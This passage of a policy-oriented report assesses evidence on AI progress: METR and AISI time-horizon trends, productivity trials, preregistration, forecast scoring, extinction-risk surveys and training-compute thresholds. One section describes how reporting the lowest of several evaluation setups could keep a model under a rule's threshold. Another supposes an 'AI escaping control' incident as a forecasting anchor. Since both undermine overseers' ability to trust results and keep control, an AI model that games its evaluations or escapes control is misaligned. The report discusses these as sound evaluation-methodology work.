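These rates don't show how many AI figures would replicate, because the audits mostly tested whether an effect exists, while AI estimates are mostly trends and test scores. Hardly anyone doubts that AI models are improving. If one group found time horizons doubling every four months and another found them doubling every eight, both would report significant growth, so the usual criterion would count the second result as a successful replication of the first. But horizons would grow eightfold in a year at the faster rate and less than threefold at the slower one.

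An official comparing two trends should ask whether the growth rates differ by more than their margins of error, and whether both rates would lead to the same rule.

The shrinkage seen in replications may well carry over to AI trend estimates. If companies and journalists draw attention to the benchmark with the steepest rise, a second measure will tend to show slower progress. Tyner and colleagues warn that an original study and its replication can share a faulty measure, in which case they will agree and both be wrong, and this also applies to AI estimates.

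### How much of the evidence comes from one programme

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as a forecast of AI milestones and became an audit of the public data. It covers 62 AI systems and the measurements published about them up to 12 August 2026. Of 71 quantitative results, 52 (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme.

Those 52 results are not 52 replications, because they almost certainly include two points from the same curve for each of 26 systems. The audit records a 50% and an 80% horizon for each system, which adds up to 52. The 26 curves also share the same tasks, human timings and fitting method.

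If each of the 26 horizons were wrong by about 30% for unrelated reasons, most of the errors would cancel, and the average would be wrong by about 6%. But if METR had overestimated how long people need for its tasks, making every horizon 30% too long, the average would also be 30% too long, and testing another hundred models would not help. In March, METR corrected a real shared error, a fault in the fitting program that had lengthened the horizons of all the recent models.

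Costa also found that only seven of the 62 systems had both a training-compute estimate and a time horizon. Developers of closed models, which outsiders cannot download, had mostly not disclosed their compute, and none of the open-weight models in the sample had a time horizon. Seven systems are far too few to test whether more compute reliably leads to longer time horizons, although the EU and California set thresholds that rely on compute as a usable guide to capability.

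The figure of seven partly reflects Costa's choice to use only METR's newer task suite in the audit. A table from Epoch AI pairs compute estimates with horizons from the older suite for 15 model versions, including open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Some of the compute estimates are rough. The one for GPT-5 ranges from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which includes California's threshold.

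Costa, the audit's only author, selected systems partly because they had the records needed for the planned forecast. The audit's percentages therefore describe that sample, not the whole field, and a wider list of benchmarks would probably give METR a smaller share. Costa has published the data tables and scripts, so others can repeat the count with a different selection.

### METR's old and new task suites

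In January, METR (2026) replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with one of 228. On the new suite, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied annual growth from about 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold.

The new doubling time is just inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. This is weak evidence of agreement, because the interval allows for a completely new set of tasks and the two suites overlap heavily. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, counts 1,707 test runs and 155 tasks that appear in both releases. Those tasks make up two-thirds of the new suite, so the two results should agree more closely than results from separate suites would.

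Costa compared the seven systems that had results on both suites. A doubling of the horizon on the old suite corresponded to roughly a 2.3-fold rise on the new one. It would have corresponded to a doubling if the new suite had changed every horizon by the same factor. On a logarithmic scale, the slope is 1.21, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 31 shared systems.

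Much of this result depends on one old model, GPT-4. The new suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 57% and 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Applying Costa's method to METR's January figures gives a slope of about 1.26 for all seven systems, but only about 1.03 without the two GPT-4 versions. Costa checked the result by removing one system at a time, so at least one version of GPT-4 always remained.

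METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. An analyst who joined old scores to new ones without adjusting for this could mistake a change of tasks for a change in AI progress.

### Two measures that sped up in 2024

Epoch AI's capability index draws on many benchmarks, so it provides a more independent comparison. Epoch AI reports that the best score rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, a 1.85-fold acceleration (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1). METR's time horizons show a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

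The two sets of scores come from different organisations, but Epoch AI analysed both by looking for a single date at which a straight trend became steeper. October 2024 is outside the 90% interval for the index's turning point, which ends in August. Both measures show that progress sped up, but their estimates of when and by how much differ. The index's trend also rests on only 17 record-setting scores.

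Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curve shapes on four measures, judging each curve by how well it predicted later results. The index, METR's horizons and a set of mathematics benchmarks all showed acceleration. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, did not. It had only about a year of results from before reasoning models appeared, so the comparison could have missed a real change.

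The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, which makes it easy to train models on them. A company that trained its models harder on such problems could raise all three measures at once. Progress elsewhere may be slower. METR added more open-ended tasks in November, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful.

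### The British government's own measurements

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has come closer to an independent replication of METR's trend. It used its own cybersecurity tasks and timed human experts on more than a third of them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the 80% time horizon doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 until February 2026. When any single model was left out, the estimate was between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks.

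This agreement is good evidence that the fast growth METR found is not specific to METR's tasks. It is weaker evidence that time horizons are a sound measure, because AISI adopted the method from METR. Both organisations also rely on estimated human times for many tasks, and AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more. METR has moved its tests to AISI's Inspect software, but its comparison suggests the software affects horizons less than the choice of tasks does.

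The closeness of the two doubling times, 4.7 and 4.2 months, also depends on the period covered and the computing budget. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* earlier gave a doubling time of about eight months for cyber tasks, using results from early 2023 onward. Soon after the February estimate, the new models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed well above the 4.7-month trend.

AISI had limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. The Decoder reports that with 50 million tokens, the trend was about 60% steeper, and horizons doubled every 40 to 50 days instead of every 67 to 91. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that tests with small fixed budgets may miss progress in models' ability to use extra computing.

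An official could conclude from both programmes that horizons on software and cyber tasks have been doubling in months rather than years. An official who wrote a doubling time of 4.2 or 4.7 months into a rule would also need to state the tasks, period, success rate and budget.

### A productivity trial and its repeat

METR has also measured how AI affects people's work, which is a different kind of evidence from test scores. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers submitted 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to save time.

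METR (2026) began a second trial that August with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks.

| Trial | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, ten returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

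The second trial did not reproduce the slowdown. Chance is a poor explanation for the change among the returning developers, since it would produce a change that large only about twice in a hundred trials. AI tools had improved in the meantime, so the original finding could have been right for early 2025 but outdated by the end of the year.

METR considers the new data unreliable because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made recruitment harder too. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger than those in the table.

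The two trials are also far from independent, because METR ran both with the same basic design, and ten developers took part in both. Neither the 19% slowdown nor the 18% saving is a sound figure for officials to quote as current. METR is considering other designs, including one in which each developer works either entirely with AI or entirely without it. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but METR expects that even more of them would decline to take part.

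## Registering forecasts and evaluations in advance

SCORE's replication rate ranged from 29% to 75%, depending on the criterion for success, so a team that chose its criterion after seeing the results could have reported whichever rate it preferred. Preregistration removes this choice. Researchers post a dated plan on a registry before they have results, and readers later compare the plan with the report. Researchers can still run unplanned analyses, but readers can see which analyses were unplanned.

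### How choosing afterwards distorts results

Suppose an evaluator compares a new model with its predecessor on twenty kinds of dishonest behaviour, and the two models are equally honest. At the usual 5% significance level, each comparison has a 5% chance of falsely finding a difference. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A report that mentions only that finding will look convincing, and anyone who re-runs its code will get the same result. A reader who had a list of all twenty comparisons, registered in advance, would expect about one false finding by chance. The evaluator could also use a significance level of 0.25% for each comparison, which keeps the overall chance of a false finding just under 5%.

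Scores have the same problem. Suppose a team tests a model with ten equally good setups, and each score has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 3 points. The highest of the ten scores will be too high by an average of 1.54 standard errors, or about 4.6 points, so a model whose true score is 60% would appear to score about 64.6%. The inflation is smaller if every setup uses the same questions, because an easy batch raises all ten scores together. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the inflation is about 3.3 points.

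A company that wants to avoid a rule can instead report the lowest of the ten scores. That score is on average 4.6 points too low, so a model with a true score of 53% would appear to score 48.4%, just under the 50% threshold in the invented rule.

Choosing the best setup is legitimate when testing what a model can do at its best, as long as the reported score comes from a fresh set of exercises that the team kept back. If the chosen setup scored 65% only through luck, its score on the fresh set will tend to fall back towards 60%, but if it really is better, it will stay near 65%. The fresh set needs about 750 unrelated exercises to tell 65% from 60% reliably. The team can use it only once, because a team that sees a disappointing result, changes the prompt and tries again has turned it into another tuning set.

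### Heart trials before and after registration

Medicine offers striking evidence that registration matters. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US heart, lung and blood institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been listed on the public register ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

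Registration requires researchers to name their main outcome in advance, so they can't measure ten things and present the one that improved as the main result. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterward, the success rate might have been similar to the rate before 2000.

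Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that they cannot show registration caused the drop. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials. The choice of measure does not explain the drop. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or the state of the arteries, which are easier to change than deaths or heart attacks, but successes also fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21 among trials that counted deaths or events such as heart attacks and strokes. Timing is a bigger difficulty than the choice of measure, because 18 of the 25 later trials began in the 1990s and the register opened only in 2000, so their researchers must have registered them partway through.

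### Gaps between the plan and the paper

Psychology has more direct comparisons, and they are less encouraging. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples and more often justified their sample size, but they did not report fewer positive results or smaller effects.

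Earlier comparisons had found differences, the largest of them for registered reports, in which reviewers judge the plan before the researchers collect any data. In one comparison that van den Akker and colleagues summarise, 44% of registered reports supported their first hypothesis, against 96% of ordinary papers. Journals normally agree to publish a registered report whatever the result, so researchers have much less reason to hunt for a positive one. Researchers may also choose this route for riskier hypotheses, which would explain some of the gap. Parapsychology offers an unusual check because most scientists think it has no real effects to find. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, note that an early form of registered report also produced fewer significant results there than ordinary articles.

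Ordinary preregistration achieves less partly because authors depart from their plans without saying so. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked all 27 studies that earned a preregistration badge in *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. Two followed their plans exactly, one disclosed every change, 15 disclosed only some changes, and nine disclosed none. Changing a plan can be sensible, if a measuring instrument breaks, for instance, but a reader who sees the badge and doesn't open the plan will assume that nothing changed. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only four of the papers checked, or 28%, had kept to their plans or disclosed every change.

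A 2023 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* tested these practices. It reported that 86% of its replications had succeeded and credited "rigour-enhancing practices" that included preregistration and large samples. One of its authors, Brian Nosek, works at the Center for Open Science, which promotes preregistration. Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer soon objected that the design could not show that these practices explained the result, according to *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023). The project had no comparison group of studies done without the practices.

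In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, Bak-Coleman and Devezer (2024) used the registered documents to show that the project had originally planned to study whether merely investigating an effect makes it shrink, rather than replicability. They also showed that the authors had not preregistered the analyses behind the headline claim, although the paper said they had. The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. Its *Retraction Note* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2024) also cites outcomes and analyses chosen with knowledge of the data. The authors accept that their statements about preregistration were wrong but reject the journal's other concerns.

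Experienced researchers, reviewers and editors all let a false statement about registration through, and it was discovered because two people compared the paper with the plan. A government that accepts "preregistered" as a mark of quality should have someone make the same comparison. The retraction does not show that preregistration fails, and the 86% figure might be right.

### A protocol for AI evaluations

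Few people preregister AI research. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, hosted preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021, where reviewers judged proposals before the authors ran the experiments. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams describe the workshops as small, with few submissions.

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out the most detailed proposal for AI evaluations, a six-phase protocol. Evaluators set their goals, choose methods and write a project plan, then register all three before collecting any data. They then run the tests, analyse the results and draw conclusions. Finally, they add a report to the registration and explain every departure from the plan. The registration can be private, which suits tests whose details would help an attacker. Two of the ten authors work at the EU's AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity.

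Carro and colleagues apply the protocol to five published studies after the fact and to one hypothetical case. These examples show that evaluators can fill in the forms, but they cannot show that doing so prevents selective reporting. The protocol is also a poor fit for very urgent tests, open-ended exploration and studies of how much AI helps people do something. It leaves open how results should determine whether a company releases a model, so a regulator would have to add that part. For the invented test of 200 flawed programs, a plan could contain these entries:

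| Item | Entry in the plan | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Construct (the thing to measure) | Skill at finding security flaws in unfamiliar programs | Relabelling the result later as general hacking ability, or as mere recall |
| Tasks | 200 newly written exercises, with a rule for removing faulty ones | Removing exercises because of how the model did on them |
| Setup | Model version, tools, grader and three tries, with the prompt chosen on 50 other exercises | Reporting the best or worst of many setups |
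| Threshold | A score above 50%, with a stated method for the interval | Switching between the score and one end of its interval |
| Decision | Security review if the whole interval is above 50%, and 200 more exercises if it includes 50% | Deciding after the fact that a high score does not matter |

A team can keep the exercises secret and still prove later that it used the ones it promised. To do this, it publishes a digital fingerprint of the file in advance, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. Reuel and colleagues include preregistration in their framework for reporting evaluations but leave the plans to separate registries, because published scores rarely come with a record of what the team decided beforehand.

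### Private runs before the plan

A drug trial takes years, so a plan registered early is good evidence that nobody had seen the results. But a developer can test its own model in an afternoon, look at the score and register a "plan" the next morning. Carro and colleagues think public feedback would discourage this, since a reviewer may ask for changes that make the secret result unusable. A stronger safeguard is for someone outside the company to write the exercises and withhold them until the plan is public.

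Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose another safeguard for research that uses language models to classify data. Researchers register the full procedure, then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards, so they cannot have tuned the procedure to that model. In the period the paper covers, the median wait for a new model would have been about ten days.

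They tested the idea on two questions with known answers. The first was how many scientific peer reviews from 2020 AI had written, which should be none. The second was how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two ordinary days, which is about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, and counted a false finding when a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or rated the second day lower in calories at least 53% of the time. When they ran the same procedure on the next model, the false finding disappeared in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diets. In the part of the study they had preregistered, it disappeared in six of seven cases.

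The diet result is less impressive than it looks because the 53% threshold is so close to 50%. A model guessing at random on 100 pairs of days would reach it about 31% of the time. In the study, about 24% of all valid results reached it, and procedures that had reached it on one model did so on the next 27% of the time. Most of these false findings were probably due to chance and so were unlikely to repeat. The experiment is weaker evidence about a prompt deliberately written to push every model towards the same wrong answer. The method also cannot help a regulator who needs the score of one particular model, because testing the next model doesn't measure that one.

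Registering a prediction is also a way to test whether a model's evaluation results indicate how it will behave elsewhere. GovAI's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* describes giving someone a model's results on one set of tests and asking them to predict its results on another. A judge then runs the second set and grades the prediction. A company that claims its safety tests show how a model will behave in use could make such predictions before release. If the predictions were often wrong, regulators would have grounds to doubt the claim.

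### Resolution criteria, time stamps and scores

A forecast needs a resolution criterion, which is a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether it came true. "AI will soon reason as well as people" has none. "A model will score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by 30 November 2026" is much more specific but omits the test setup. It would have come true on setups adapted to the provider and failed on the standard setup, where the best score was 79%. A usable question specifies the measure, its version, the setup, the source of the result, the deadline, and what happens if the source stops publishing.

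A time stamp shows that a forecast came before the event. Forecasters should keep every dated version, because someone who revises a forecast each month can otherwise point to whichever one turned out best. They should also register all their forecasts in one place, because among a thousand people making bold claims about AI, a few will be right by luck, and those are the ones people will quote later.

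The Brier score is the usual measure of accuracy for forecasts given as percentages. For each question it is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The forecaster's score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

| Event | Happened? | Ann's forecast | Ann's penalty | Ben's forecast | Ben's penalty |
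|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| B | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 60% | 0.16 |
| C | No | 80% | 0.64 | 40% | 0.16 |
| D | No | 10% | 0.01 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Average | | | 0.19 | | 0.16 |

Ann was closer on three of the four events but has the worse score, because she was confident and wrong about event C. Under this formula, forecasters also get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a penalty of 0.21 for answering 70% and 0.25 for answering 90%.

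Brier scores are comparable only between people who answered the same questions, since some sets of questions are much easier than others. Many questions about AI also depend on the general pace of progress, so a forecaster who misjudges that pace may miss twenty questions at once because of what is closer to a single mistake.

### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of events. The general public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and a reader who took their "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done fairly well. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach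 a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd puts the total at $100 billion by July. Todd had predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

For the review, Todd both chose and judged the forecasts after the events, a weakness that preregistration would have removed. Todd had also argued in 2025 that very capable AI might arrive by 2030, and so had something to gain from the verdict that others' forecasts were too slow. But the review is just as critical of Todd's own numbers.

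Epoch AI's earlier comparison, *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, is more favorable to forecasters. The median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The one large miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where the forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. The forecasters were predicting benchmark scores about a year ahead, and 2026 brought faster change. Even so, their larger misses were underestimates, as Todd describes.

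The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, has the best long record because it registered its questions early. In 2022 it brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast risks to humanity. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that they forecast and debated in four stages over about four months. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-range questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated how fast AI would progress, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025, so the forecasts received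 Brier penalties of 0.95 and 0.84, close to the maximum of 1.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, covers a wave that asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert forecast was 2050 and the median superforecaster forecast was 2047. The record since 2022 suggests that these dates are more likely to be too late than too early. It does not show how much to adjust them, because a one-year error in forecasting when a benchmark score will be reached is little guide to how far off a date in the 2040s might be.

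The panel also shows that a question's wording can easily mislead. One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would later choose each as the best match. The institute at first presented the answers as the probability of each scenario. But a person who answers 30% for rapid progress may be sure that progress will be moderate and expect three panellists in ten to disagree. The institute revised its report after critics pointed this out, according to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

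### Estimates of extinction risk

In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. Months of debate barely narrowed the gap.

Waiting will not show whether the experts' 3% estimate or the superforecasters' 0.4% estimate was more accurate, because telling them apart would take something like a hundred comparable cases and there is only one. Nobody will be able to score the forecasts if humanity does not survive. If it does, the Brier penalty will be 0.0009 for the experts and 0.00001 for the superforecasters, both trivial compared with the 0.16 that Ben received for each cautious guess.

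Superforecasters gave the lower estimate of extinction risk, and their short-range forecasts underestimated AI progress by more. If their risk estimate relied on slow progress, it is probably too low. But the estimate also depends on whether very capable systems would try to harm people and whether safeguards would stop them. Accurate forecasts of mathematics benchmarks are little evidence of good judgement on either question.

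Surveys of AI researchers have a similar limit. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later judged their answers, taken together, "just right". Yet the researchers gave very different dates for nearly the same event. They expected machines to do every task better than people in about 45 years, but thought it would take about 122 years for them to be able to do every occupation.

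Wording has a similar effect on answers about extinction. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 5%. Another group in the survey was asked about the same outcome happening because people fail to control AI. Their median was 10%, even though this narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. About 15% of the researchers invited took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond.

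A forecaster can make a long-range estimate partly checkable by linking it to events in the next few years. Suppose a forecaster puts the long-range risk of catastrophe at 3%. They also register a 60% chance of a serious incident of AI escaping control by 2028 if the world is on course for catastrophe, and a 20% chance if it is not. If the incident occurs, their estimate should rise to 0.018/(0.018 + 0.194), or about 8.5%. If no such incident occurs by then, it should fall to about 1.5%. A forecaster who then leaves the estimate at 3% has to explain why. Skeptics can register their own figures, and comparing the two sets would show which events could narrow the disagreement.

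Short-range forecasts will soon be easy to produce in large numbers. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but that nobody yet knows how well this holds for other kinds, including questions about what would follow if some event occurred. A government could use them to make hundreds of dated short-range forecasts a month and score the results within the year. For forecasts of extinction, an official can do little more than quote the exact question, say who answered it, and give the spread of answers next to the median.

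## Checking claims that depend on confidential data or closed models

Unlike forecasters, who can publish everything behind a forecast, AI companies seldom publish everything behind a claim about their own models. A model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are valuable and open to misuse. Training records would help competitors. Tests of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen contain questions and answers that should not be made public.

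Companies also withdraw closed models. In July 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from its API less than five months after releasing it, and nobody could repeat a test through the API after that. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models, so researchers could still re-run tests on them, but only with the company's help.

Outsiders normally cannot test an unreleased model. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press report on figures that Anthropic published, lists three such models from August, September and November 2026. On Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the November model scores 186.3, compared with 179.4 for the company's best released model.

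### Two ways to estimate training compute

Outsiders estimate a closed model's training compute either by counting operations or from the hardware and its running time.

For each token, the model multiplies an input by each parameter and adds up the results, which takes about two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust the parameters, which takes about four more. The total is about six operations per parameter per token, or 6 × N × D for N parameters and D tokens. If a model uses only part of its network for each token, N includes only the active parameters.

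Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, calculates the training compute of the large 2017 Transformer. Adding up the layers gives 3.1 × 10^8 operations per token, or 9.3 × 10^8 with the backward pass. The model trained for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens, which brings the total to about 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The shorter formula, which counts six operations per parameter per token, gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP when applied to all 213 million parameters, or 37% more. Most of the difference comes from about 62 million parameters in lookup tables, which the model reads without doing any arithmetic.

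The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and their utilisation, the share of that speed they reach in practice. Epoch AI puts utilisation at 30–50% for large training runs. The same Transformer took 84 hours on eight P100 processors, each with a peak of about 9.5 trillion operations a second:

8 × 302,400 seconds × 9.5 × 10^12 × 0.3 ≈ 6.9 × 10^18 FLOP

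At 50% utilisation the estimate is 1.15 × 10^19, so the count falls near the bottom of the range. "Attention Is All You Need" assumed the chips ran at about full speed and reported 2.3 × 10^19, more than three times the count.

Someone estimating a closed model's training compute may not know its parameter count or which chips it was trained on. One fallback is to plot benchmark scores against compute for models whose compute is known, then read off the compute that would match the closed model's scores. Epoch AI warns against using such estimates to study how benchmarks relate to compute, since the estimates already assume that relationship. They are also too high when a developer's methods are unusually efficient, because the model's good scores then look like the result of a larger training run.

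Epoch AI labels each entry in its database by confidence and gives a 90% range for each label. The last two columns below show those ranges applied to California's threshold.

| Label | Typical basis | 90% range | Clearly above 10^26 FLOP | Clearly below 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Reported figures, or a standard guess at utilisation | 3 times either way | Over 3 × 10^26 | Under 3.3 × 10^25 |
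| Likely | Further gaps, such as an unknown number format | 10 times either way | Over 10^27 | Under 10^25 |
| Speculative | Plausible ranges for hardware and training time | 31 times either way | Over 3.1 × 10^27 | Under 3.2 × 10^24 |

GPT-4's figure relies on second-hand reports and is in the speculative group. An official with a speculative estimate of 2 × 10^26 for a model knows very little about whether it is above or below the threshold.

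### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

In a rare disclosure on 4 December 2026, Anthropic revealed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Public estimates had typically been too high. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, attributes the disclosure to two of the company's founders, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. McCandlish added that the figure includes training after the main run, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong.

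A reply in that thread shows how easily an outside estimate can be wrong. The commenter Vladimir Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens of training text per parameter, which gives 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After the disclosure, Nesov changed the guess to about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Together, these modest changes cut the estimated compute by three quarters, because a smaller model also needs less text. The new guess does not confirm Anthropic's statement, since Nesov chose it to fit.

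The disclosure is a problem for California's SB 53 because a Claude model below the law's threshold of 10^26 operations could be released without published risk summaries, even if it were more capable than a rival's model above the threshold. Anthropic itself is probably still covered, because its word "most" allows for some models above the threshold, and Nesov thinks the Mythos and Fable models may be among them. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it still covers a model just under 10^26. But Anthropic also said that many models used considerably less than 10^26, without saying how much less.

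Kaplan expects the problem to grow. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run passing 10^26 FLOP. If he is right, California's threshold would capture inefficient developers as much as dangerous models. Anthropic has argued since June for lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP for large developers, but that would only delay the problem. If the compute needed for a given level of capability fell threefold a year, efficiency gains would offset the tenfold cut in about two years.

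The disclosure also affects trend estimates. Suppose public figures show the leading models going from 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP in two years, or about 4.5-fold growth a year. If the second figure should be 7 × 10^25, growth was only about 2.6-fold a year. This correction doesn't affect Erben and colleagues' estimate of four- to five-fold growth a year, which only covers the period up to 2024.

Anthropic's figure is self-reported and vague. The company does not list the models, give an amount for any of them or explain what it counted. The last omission matters because many developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, and rules typically count only the small model's training, as Epoch AI points out in an essay written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. A released model could therefore be under 10^26 FLOP while the unreleased model it was trained to imitate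 was well over. The compute used to generate training text with other models can also go uncounted. For Microsoft's phi-4, this took about a quarter as much compute as the main training run. The EU counts such compute, but President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, did not.

A company has a motive to say that its models fall below a regulatory threshold. Anthropic's motive is weaker than usual here because it is asking for a lower threshold that would cover more of its own models. Its statement deserves more weight than an outsider's speculative estimate, but a regulator should still ask to see the records. Training compute is suited to such an audit because the developer plans it before training starts and can document it afterwards.

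### Why the published loss curves have different scales

The compute figures accompanied a disclosure of pretraining loss, which is a model's loss after the main training run on text, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published this loss for OpenAI's models on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better. Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

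OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237. These losses do not show which model predicts text better, because each company used its own text and units. OpenAI used code from its own codebase, which may be easier or harder to predict than Anthropic's text.

The way a model divides text into tokens also changes its loss per token. Suppose two equally good models each need 120 units of information to reconstruct the same passage. If one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects to OpenAI's proposal on these grounds, saying that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word. Measuring loss per character on the same passages would remove the difference, but someone would have to run both companies' unreleased models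 on those passages.

The shapes of the curves are easier to compare than their heights, but they have problems too. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a worry that OpenAI did not correct for a new way of splitting text into tokens that it introduced with GPT-4o. If the newer method produces fewer tokens, it would raise the loss per token, hide some of the progress made before 2025 and make the later acceleration look sharper. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI's text sample was small.

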